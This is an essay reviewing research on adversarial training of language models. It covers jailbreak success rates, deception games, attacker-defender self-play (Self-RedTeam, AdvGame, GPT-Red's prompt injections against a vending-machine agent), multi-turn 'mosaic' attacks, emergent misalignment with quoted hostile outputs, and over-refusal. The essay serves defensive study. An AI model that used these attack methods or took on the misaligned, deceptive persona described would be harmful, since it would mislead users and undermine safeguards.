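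The same reasoning applies to software. A model that had never read about security could probably still tell a security bulletin from a recipe. Finding the flaw in a program is harder, because faulty code uses the same language and often the same functions as sound code. If the medical result carries over, a model without security knowledge would do fairly well at refusing to discuss exploits and badly at reviewing code for flaws. But this extrapolates from medicine, and programming differs in a way that might help the model. Anyone who understands exactly what a program does can sometimes see that it does something its author didn't intend.

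A model that only has to withstand jailbreaks may be able to avoid the recognition problem. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything except the abilities it needs for its job. Unlearning usually requires a list of harmful material, but no list is complete, and models often fail on harmful requests it left out. Listing what to preserve avoids this. The resulting models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks much better than models trained with earlier unlearning methods, and still performed well at their own task. An assistant that can only discuss train times does not have to recognise a request for a weapon, because it cannot provide the information anyway. This is a good defence for a narrow product, but a monitor has to understand the misconduct it is looking for.

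### Why strong attackers are often hard to attack

The largest body of evidence that seems to link the two skills comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who tested 22 attacking models against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings, using four methods of writing jailbreaks and 50 harmful requests. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. A target's vulnerability declined gradually as its score approached the best attacker's, then fell rapidly once the target's score was higher.

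What mattered most was the gap between the two scores. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1, they define the gap as

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and the typical relationship across their targets, leaving out a few that fitted poorly, is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

The success rate is for the best of the methods tried, with up to 25 attempts at each request. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. By this formula, it would succeed on about 68 per cent of requests against a target that scored 0.40, 31 per cent against a target with the same score as its own, and 9 per cent against a target that scored 0.80. Model families differ in how much safety training they have had, so the rate for any particular target may be far from the formula's estimate.

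The study did not test whether knowing how to attack makes a model harder to attack, and its design could not have shown this. Panfilov and colleagues used the same exam as a proxy for both skills. A model that reasons better tends to be better both at writing jailbreaks and at seeing through them, so the two skills can improve together without one causing the other. To show that attack skill itself helps, researchers would have to take models of equal general capability, make some of them better attackers, and see whether those became better defenders.

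Four early Llama models, made by Meta, show that a model can be good at resisting attacks without being equally good at devising them. They resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the three Llama 2 models refused too readily in general, and that Llama 3 8B had been trained on examples of attacks. Either explanation would make a model more robust without making it a better attacker. Later Llama models followed the general trend again, so the early models' advantage apparently does not come with greater capability.

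The attacks in the study used a judge, a model that scored how harmful each reply was and passed the score back to the attacker. More capable models were better at recognising harm, in that their scores agreed more closely with those of an independent classifier. Panfilov and colleagues then kept the attacker the same and changed only the judge. A better judge picked out the most promising attempt more often, but the best of the 25 attempts was no more successful than before. Judging attacks and writing them contributed separately, even though both improved with general capability.

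### Liars and lie detectors

Deception offers a closer test, because researchers can measure how well the same person or model deceives and detects deception. There is some evidence that people who are good at one are also good at the other. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, put 75 people into groups of five and had them take turns giving true or false statements of their opinions while the others judged whether they were lying. Those whose lies were harder to spot also tended to be better at spotting lies, with a correlation of 0.47. This replicated an earlier result from the same laboratory, although two older studies, in which people did not interact, had found no link.

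The connection between lying well and detecting lies may not come from practice at lying. People who thought lying was more acceptable lied more successfully, and Wright and colleagues suggest that these people may lie more often. Yet they were no better than anyone else at detecting lies. The group as a whole was right only 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, so even if the connection is real, it did not give most people a useful skill.

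Language models' abilities to cause harm and to recognise it seem to have developed unevenly. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a text version of a party game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being found out. Over 2,054 games, they rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate, using the system that ranks chess players. Models trained to reason through problems, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller models that lacked this training.

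The game could explain part of this difference. A crewmate is one of five and can also win when the team finishes its chores, so a model that excels at spotting liars affects the result less than one that excels as an impostor. But *WOLF* (2025) lists several earlier studies with a similar pattern, including one in which GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor and was weak at detecting other liars.

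A simpler game gets around the problem of teammates. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the party game Mafia to a single argument among three players. A detective knows who the killer is and says so, the killer denies it, and a villager who knows nothing has to decide which of them to believe. They describe the killer's chance *p* of winning as

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

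where *m* is how well the killer deceives, *d* is how well the detective gets the truth across, and *v* is how sensitive the villager is to the difference. If *v* is zero, the villager might as well toss a coin.

They estimated all three numbers for ten models from 14,000 games. As villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, identified the killer 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, did so 50.6 per cent of the time and came last, behind models with only 7 or 8 billion weights. In one game it told the detective "your certainty is compelling" and then voted against the detective. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But these models clearly did not get better at detecting deception automatically as they became more capable.

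Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also built a lie detector that had no ability to lie. It was a probe with only about 5,000 weights that read the activations of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. They trained it on contrasting honest and dishonest text unrelated to the game. Given one deceptive and one honest move from the game, it ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious about 99 per cent of the time. However, the probe needed access to the inside of the deceiving model, which a monitor reading only messages would not have. And since nearly all the deception came from impostors, the probe may have been detecting the model's assigned role as much as anything deceptive in a particular move.

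## Training one model to attack and defend, compared with training two

If attack skill makes a model a better defender, a model that practises both attack and defence should be harder to attack than one that practises only defence. Several teams have trained models to attack and defend, some using one model for both roles and others using a separate model for each. Their results are good evidence that a defender benefits from practice against varied attacks, but much weaker evidence that the defender should write those attacks itself.

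### How Self-RedTeam trains one model in two roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam plays many rounds of a short game. A round goes like this:

1. The system draws a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests for training and testing safety. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless but have similar wording, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
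2. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. It should make a harmful request harder to recognise while keeping its aim, or make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, replies to the rewritten request.
4. A separate model called WildGuard acts as judge. It decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
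5. Each role receives a reward based on those three decisions.
6. The training algorithm changes the shared weights to make well-rewarded attacks and well-rewarded replies more likely.

In each role the model reasons privately before it answers, and the other role sees only the answer. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds and the rest reach the defender unchanged, so the defender practises on both plain and disguised requests.

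The defender gains *h* points for a harmless reply and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses *f* for doing the reverse. The attacker's main rewards are the negative of the defender's, so it can gain points by drawing out a harmful reply or provoking a needless refusal. Both roles also earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the seed's intent.

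With these rewards, refusing everything is a poor strategy. It earns *h* + *f* on harmful requests and *h* − *f* on harmless ones, an average of *h* if there are equal numbers of each. A defender that refuses the harmful requests and safely answers the harmless ones earns *h* + *f* every time.

A single model gets opposite rewards for the same exchange, which could easily muddle its training. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards within each role, so that the algorithm compares attacks with other attacks and replies with other replies. They found this step critical. They also mix in ordinary helpful conversations, because the game alone made models safer but worse to talk to. On a test of general helpfulness, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights won 37 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o before this training, 21 per cent after the game alone, and 38 per cent after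 the game with the added conversations.

### Why a defender at equilibrium gives safe replies

Liu and colleagues prove that every reply is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Let *r* be the judge's score for a prompt and its reply, between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores exactly 0. Let *V*(*A*, *D*) be the average score when the attacker follows strategy *A* and the defender follows strategy *D*. The defender tries to maximize *V* and the attacker tries to minimize it. Suppose *A* and *D* are in equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

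1. Suppose that *D* gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker who sent that prompt every time would bring the average score down to −1. *A* is already the best strategy against *D*, so it must do at least as well for the attacker, and *V*(*A*, *D*) is −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would score 0 against *A*.
4. The defender could therefore do better by switching to refusal, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So there is no prompt to which *D* gives an unsafe reply.

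The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and in that case the proof guarantees only that the average score for every prompt is at least zero. If safe replies to a prompt scored the maximum of 1, half of the replies could be unsafe and the average would still be zero. This problem does not arise for requests where no safe reply can score higher than a refusal, because even one unsafe reply in a thousand would bring the average below zero.

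The theorem also describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one. The zero-sum game leaves out the rewards for format and for preserving intent, which Liu and colleagues treat as limits on the strategies each side may use. They argue that strong enough penalties bring the trained game close to the one in the proof.

### Gains over training on a fixed set of requests

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests. Both kinds of training included the ordinary conversations. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

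| Model | Before training | Defence only | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, all five models did better after training in both roles than after training in defence alone. However, WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, though not these requests, and the advantage was less consistent on other tests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies to 16.1 per cent of the attacks in HarmBench after training in both roles, and 15.9 per cent after training in defence alone. On a set of role-play jailbreaks, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4 per cent.

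The models also differed in more than whether they had learned to attack. The defence-only models seem to have trained on plain requests, because the attacker rewrote half of the seeds in every version of the training except theirs. The rewritten requests also gave the models trained in both roles 50 per cent more training examples. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on disguised requests, which a large fixed set could have provided.

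There is better evidence that an attacker benefits from training against a defender that keeps learning. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while Self-RedTeam's most common tactic accounted for 30 per cent. This makes sense, since a fixed defender never learns to block a tactic that works, so training keeps rewarding the attacker for using it.

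*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), however, used a different training algorithm and found that training the two sides together could work but tended to narrow the range of attacks. A defender trained against only a narrow range may be weaker against unfamiliar attacks.

Self-RedTeam did least well against attacks spread over several messages. One automated attacker rewrites a single prompt until it works, and training cut its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. Another splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions across a conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of one prompt and one reply, so it did not include this kind of attack.

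### Two defenders with the same score

La Malfa and colleagues accept the theorem but object that a useless defender can satisfy it. Suppose the attacker sends only requests to which no safe reply scores above zero. A defender that refuses everything cannot improve its score by replying differently. The attacker cannot improve its score by changing its prompts either, since a refusal scores zero whatever the prompt, so the pair is in equilibrium.

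An ideal defender that gives the most helpful safe reply to every request is also in equilibrium with the same attacker, and it also scores zero. The two defenders differ only on harmless requests, which this attacker never sends.

Self-RedTeam's reward for answering harmless requests makes excessive refusal less likely, but one version of the training still led the model to refuse many of them. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 without the private reasoning and the ordinary conversations, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98.4 per cent to 52.8 per cent. With both included, it answered 93.6 per cent.

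Liu and several of the researchers behind the objection later worked together on *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). They repeat that equilibrium alone does not make a defender useful. They propose considering only defenders that never fail, then choosing the one that is most helpful on its worst harmless case.

### Whether the two updates collide

Liu and colleagues think it helps to start both roles from the same weights, because the model can then find and correct its own blind spots. La Malfa and colleagues think that sharing weights weakens the attacker. They base this argument on the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights.

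The defender wants to raise *V* and the attacker wants to raise −*V*. If both followed the gradient of their full objective through the same weights, the two gradients would cancel exactly and the model would learn nothing. Each role's gradient must therefore run only through its own output, which means the reply for the defender and the attack for the attacker. The combined update is then

E[*r* (∇log *p*(reply given attack) − ∇log *p*(attack))]

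where E is the average over many exchanges, *r* is the defender's score, *p* is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and ∇log *p* is the change in the weights that would make that text more likely.

When the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, so the update makes the harmful reply less likely and the attack more likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same weights. In their view, the model gradually stops producing attacks it can already resist but doesn't find stronger ones, and it gets worse at both attacking and defending.

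However, an attacker with its own weights should also drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work. Sharing weights matters only if learning in one role affects the other. The inner product *d* · *a* measures this effect, where *d* is the defender's part of the update and *a* is the attacker's. When it is negative, an update that improves the replies makes the attacks worse, and vice versa. When it is close to zero, the roles barely affect each other. The formula for the combined update does not determine which of these will happen. In a large model that receives different instructions for each role, the inner product may well be close to zero.

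Llama 3.1 did show a sign of interference. During Self-RedTeam's training, it refused about 25 per cent of requests to write an attack, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1 per cent or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's strong habit of refusing carried over into the attacking role through the shared weights. A separate Llama attacker would probably start with the same habit, but training could remove it without making the defender more willing to comply.

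### Separate adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues call their alternative, the frozen model with an adapter for each role, anchored bipolicy self-play. An adapter adds a small correction to some of the frozen weights, so the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of a table of weights *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, two narrow tables with far fewer numbers than *W*. Their largest adapters added about 250 million weights to a 14-billion-weight model, roughly 2 per cent. With separate adapters, the attacker can affect the defender only through the prompts it writes.

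Adapter training produced stronger attackers than Self-RedTeam. Both were tested on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply gave substantial harmful help. Against the original Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the adapter-trained attacker succeeded 35 per cent of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 18 per cent. At 7 billion weights, the rates were 24 and 9 per cent. The adapter-trained attackers wrote much longer prompts that surrounded the request with more context, though the smaller one sometimes left fragments of its own instructions in the text.

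The results for defence were mixed. These are the shares of attacks that drew a harmful reply on four of the tests, with "shared" meaning Self-RedTeam and "separate" meaning the adapters:

| Test | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard test, disguised requests | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
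| Role-play jailbreaks | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

The adapters were clearly better for the model with 3 billion weights. The two methods were about even at 7 billion, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven tests of refusing harmful requests, including three of the four in the table. The adapters also better preserved the smallest model's other abilities. Its average score on reasoning and maths tests was 74.5 per cent before training, 73.8 after training with adapters and 67.1 after Self-RedTeam.

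The large advantage at 3 billion weights may partly reflect Self-RedTeam's weak results in these tests. Liu and colleagues reported that their training cut the smallest model's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 86.6 to 53.9 per cent, but in La Malfa and colleagues' tests it fell only from 94.9 to 88.5 per cent. Training the adapters sometimes became unstable and left the model producing nonsense, such as a long string of exclamation marks.

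La Malfa and colleagues also tested each method's attackers against the other method's defenders. The adapter-trained attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17 per cent of the time at 3 billion weights and 18 per cent at 7 billion, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against the adapter-trained defenders 6 per cent of the time at both sizes. They conclude that Self-RedTeam produces a markedly more permissive defender. But the adapter-trained attackers were also at least twice as successful as Self-RedTeam's against the original models, with neither defender involved, so much of the difference must come from the attackers.

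At 7 billion weights, training two models instead of one produced a much stronger attacker but not a clearly better defender. A defender can only learn from a stronger attacker's prompts if training changes it enough, and a small adapter may limit that change.

### Defending a whole conversation

*Reflections and Fragments* extends the adapter method to the split-up attacks that Self-RedTeam had trouble with. It calls them mosaic attacks because the pieces are harmless until someone combines them.

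It proves that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent messages cannot, in general, be both perfectly safe and helpful. Two conversations can end with the same few messages, but because of earlier messages the defender can't see, answering the last request would be harmless in one and complete something dangerous in the other. Since the defender can't tell the two conversations apart, it must refuse the harmless request to be certain of never answering the dangerous one.

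In this case the defender lacks memory, and skill at attacking would not replace it. The paper proposes keeping a running record, called a watchman, of the earlier information needed to judge whether the next answer is safe. A perfect record may need a number of possible states that grows exponentially, so a practical one will sometimes miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

In experiments with three open models, including one from the Qwen3.6 family, training over several turns with separate adapters improved both attack and defense. The defenders also became more robust against attackers whose harmful aims had not appeared in training.

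### Two full models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present AdvGame, a method that trains the attacker and defender as two models that share no weights. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request, and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge picks the better reply to each version and the better of the two attacks. Training makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because language models are more reliable at comparing two answers than at scoring one.

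AdvGame also drops the zero-sum rule. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, since gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender treats a request as the wrong kind, by complying when the seed is harmful or deflecting when it is harmless. Deflecting means offering safe information on a related subject instead of an answer.

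AdvGame also penalises each model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Paulus and colleagues show that this leaves only one equilibrium in an idealised version of the game, where training can set the probability of every reply independently. That would rule out the tie in the game that La Malfa and colleagues analyse, where always refusing is as good a solution as the useful one.

On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, AdvGame produced a safer defender than Self-RedTeam did, and it preserved or improved general ability. AdvGame uses separate weights for the attacker and defender, but it also differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, judging and training algorithm, so any of these differences could explain the results.

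Paulus and colleagues also object to sharing on more basic grounds. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. This is a fair worry about a model that will write an attack for anyone who asks. But if the ability alone made a defender unsafe, the objection would also apply to their own Qwen defender. It and the attacker both started as Qwen2.5-7B, so they presumably started with the same attack skill. For Llama, they had to start the attacker from a version with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version would not write attacks.

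La Malfa and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026 that go beyond a single shared model. MAGIC separates the attacker and defender roles and trains all the weights, while TriPlay-RL adds an evaluator as a third role to make training more stable.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a separate attacker trained on a much larger scale, with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. It faced a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, so a trick that worked on only one would have had limited use.

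Each practice scenario specified what counted as a successful attack and what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5.

OpenAI tested whether this skill carried over to new situations by recreating a prompt-injection contest in which people had competed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and human red-teamers did so in 13 per cent. These figures count scenarios, not attempts, so they also depend on how persistent each side was, but persistence is one of the main advantages of an automated attacker.

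GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used in response to each attempt. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

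Another test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a strong general model that was instructed to attack but not specially trained for it. Each tried to make a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini leak private data in ten scenarios that neither attacker had practised. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used less text. Practice at attacking therefore added to the skill that a capable model already has.

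Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of injection that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

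The 0.05 per cent figure comes from scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. One class of injection can also succeed far more often than the average. For the new class, a success rate near 10 per cent would be about 200 times the average for direct injections.

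OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and checked it for over-refusal. It reports that general abilities were unaffected, and concludes that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions and was not simply refusing legitimate requests or avoiding its tools.

GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, an attacker whose own training had finished. Liu and colleagues argue that freezing either the attacker or the defender removes the guarantee of safety. That is true of their theorem, but GPT-5.6 still became very robust by training against a frozen attacker. GPT-Red had already trained against many defenders, and it can still revise an attack after seeing how a target responds. The strength and variety of the attacks may matter more than whether the attacker's weights are still changing.

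### What the defender gains from writing attacks

All of these systems used attack skill somewhere in training, and their defenders were more robust afterwards in nearly every test. The results for GPT-5.6 are especially strong evidence that a defender can learn a great deal from another model's attacks. OpenAI evidently did not need to train GPT-5.6 as a specialist attacker to make it resist one. But GPT-5.6 surely had some attack skill from its general training, so the results do not show that a defender with none could learn as much.

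Self-RedTeam's lead at 14 billion weights is the best evidence for training one model to do both. Writing attacks could have helped the larger model to resist them. The lead could also have arisen because Self-RedTeam changed all of the model's weights, while La Malfa and colleagues' adapters changed the equivalent of about 2 per cent. AdvGame trained full models in separate roles and did better than Self-RedTeam, but it also used different rewards and a different judge.

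None of these experiments directly tested whether learning to write attacks makes a model a better defender. A direct test would train all the weights of two identical copies of a model. Both copies would learn to resist the same stream of attacks, but only one would also learn to write attacks. If that copy resisted an unfamiliar attacker better, without refusing more harmless requests, learning to write attacks would have made it a better defender.

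For now, the strongest argument for using one model in both roles is that it takes fewer resources than using two. Adapters weaken this argument because they separate the roles while adding very little to the model's size. Sharing a model also leaves the trained ability to attack in the finished product, which matters if someone can elicit it with the attacker's instructions or if the attack training changes how the model behaves in its other work. A developer with the resources for a separate attacker, or a separate adapter, has little reason on present evidence to train the defender to attack.

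## Does practice at attacking change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Training a model to do one harmful thing can make it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or declared that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

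Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the more capable GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

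Slipping a flaw into a trusting user's program is an attack, so the result is a warning to anyone who trains a model to attack and then relies on it for other work. Betley and colleagues give red-teaming as an example of the narrow fine-tuning that companies commonly do.

### The same code, openly requested

For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others to stop refusing harmful requests. Neither group became hostile. The models trained not to refuse did what users asked, however harmful, but answered innocent questions normally. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. Learning to stop refusing is evidently a different change from becoming hostile. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers, which were retrained to stop refusing, are probably closer to the compliant models than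 to the hostile ones.

In the most informative comparison, the assistant's replies were identical to the insecure code in the original training set, but the user openly asked for flawed code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security class. Although both sets taught the same skill, the models trained on open requests did not become broadly misaligned.

Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect on a model's behavior elsewhere depends on the intent that the training examples imply. Fine-tuning makes the given replies more likely, and this can happen in more than one way, including a change in the model's character. If a user asks for ordinary help and gets sabotaged code, the reply is what a malicious assistant would write, so a model that becomes more like one will predict such replies better. If the user asked for the flaws, a helpful assistant would have written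 the same code, so the model can learn to produce it without changing character.

Other training sets produce the effect without teaching a dangerous skill. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that another copy of the model had written when instructed to be evil. They removed the instruction from the training data, but the sequences often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model was misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require learning an attack skill, and the teaching examples suggest that learning one isn't enough to cause it. The role that the training implies seems to matter more than the skill.

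Asking openly for the insecure code clearly prevents most of the misalignment, but in at least one model, prompts resembling the training examples can still bring some of it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later repeated the training on openly requested insecure code with GPT-4.1 and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. They then put each question inside a message that resembled the training examples, with a line about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. The rate rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the rise. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

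### The characters inside a model

If training can change a model's character, there should be some trace of this in its internal activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The search went like this:

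1. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies became misaligned.
2. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same questions and measured how active each of 2.1 million features was.
3. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the fine-tuning.
4. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, one at a time, to see whether its answers became misaligned. They also tried subtracting features from the misaligned models.
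5. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and worked out what each one represented from the text that activated it.

The most powerful of the ten features was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Most of the other nine had to do with sarcasm or fiction.

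Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character, so prompting and fine-tuning can apparently bring out the same persona.

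The feature could serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature became noticeably more active once 5 per cent of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code.

The result also holds outside OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with published weights. Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and changing features in the other direction returned misaligned models nearly to normal. They also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

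Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a trait that someone names in advance. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the recipe for an "evil" vector. A model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. The researcher drops the questions on which either instruction failed to work, and computes

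*e* = average of *h*₊ − average of *h*₋

where *h*₊ is the model's average activation at a chosen layer while it writes an evil answer, *h*₋ is the same for a helpful answer, and the averages run over the remaining questions. The vector *e* is the direction that separates the two ways of answering.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding the vector to a model's activations induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. How far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector also correlates strongly with how much of the trait it then shows, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that developers can use the vectors to flag suspicious training data before they train on it. In red-teaming, a developer could check a collection of attacks for signs of an evil character before training a model on them.

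A developer can also add the evil vector during training and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the push towards evil that fits the training examples, so training builds less of it into the weights. Kaczér and colleagues found that this worked very well against emergent misalignment when models learned from written examples. But it also made the narrow bad behaviour harder to learn, which is a drawback if the developer wants the model to acquire an attack skill. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, adding the vector could stop the model from learning the task at all. Subtracting the vector has limits too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that steering against a trait at one layer does not always prevent a model from acquiring it.

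*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion rather than a change of persona. On this account, narrow fine-tuning wears away the safety training that a model already had. Erosion may contribute, but it can't fully explain the effect. Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a model that had been through pretraining only, and Wang and colleagues saw it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so neither model had safety training to lose.

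*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found, based on more than a million model responses, that misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early avoids it. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping, because their models were still getting better at writing insecure code after the misalignment began. A red team that wants the strongest possible attacker would be reluctant to stop training at that point.

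### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses the open-request result. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to misbehave when told to, but not as part of its character.

Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and all capitals. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When each training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, training put less pressure on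 it to adopt Spanish everywhere.

Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on three sets of examples, including the insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code, even without the instruction, so in this case they learned the skill without most of the bad character. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect. They think the teaching examples worked the same way, as a kind of unplanned inoculation.

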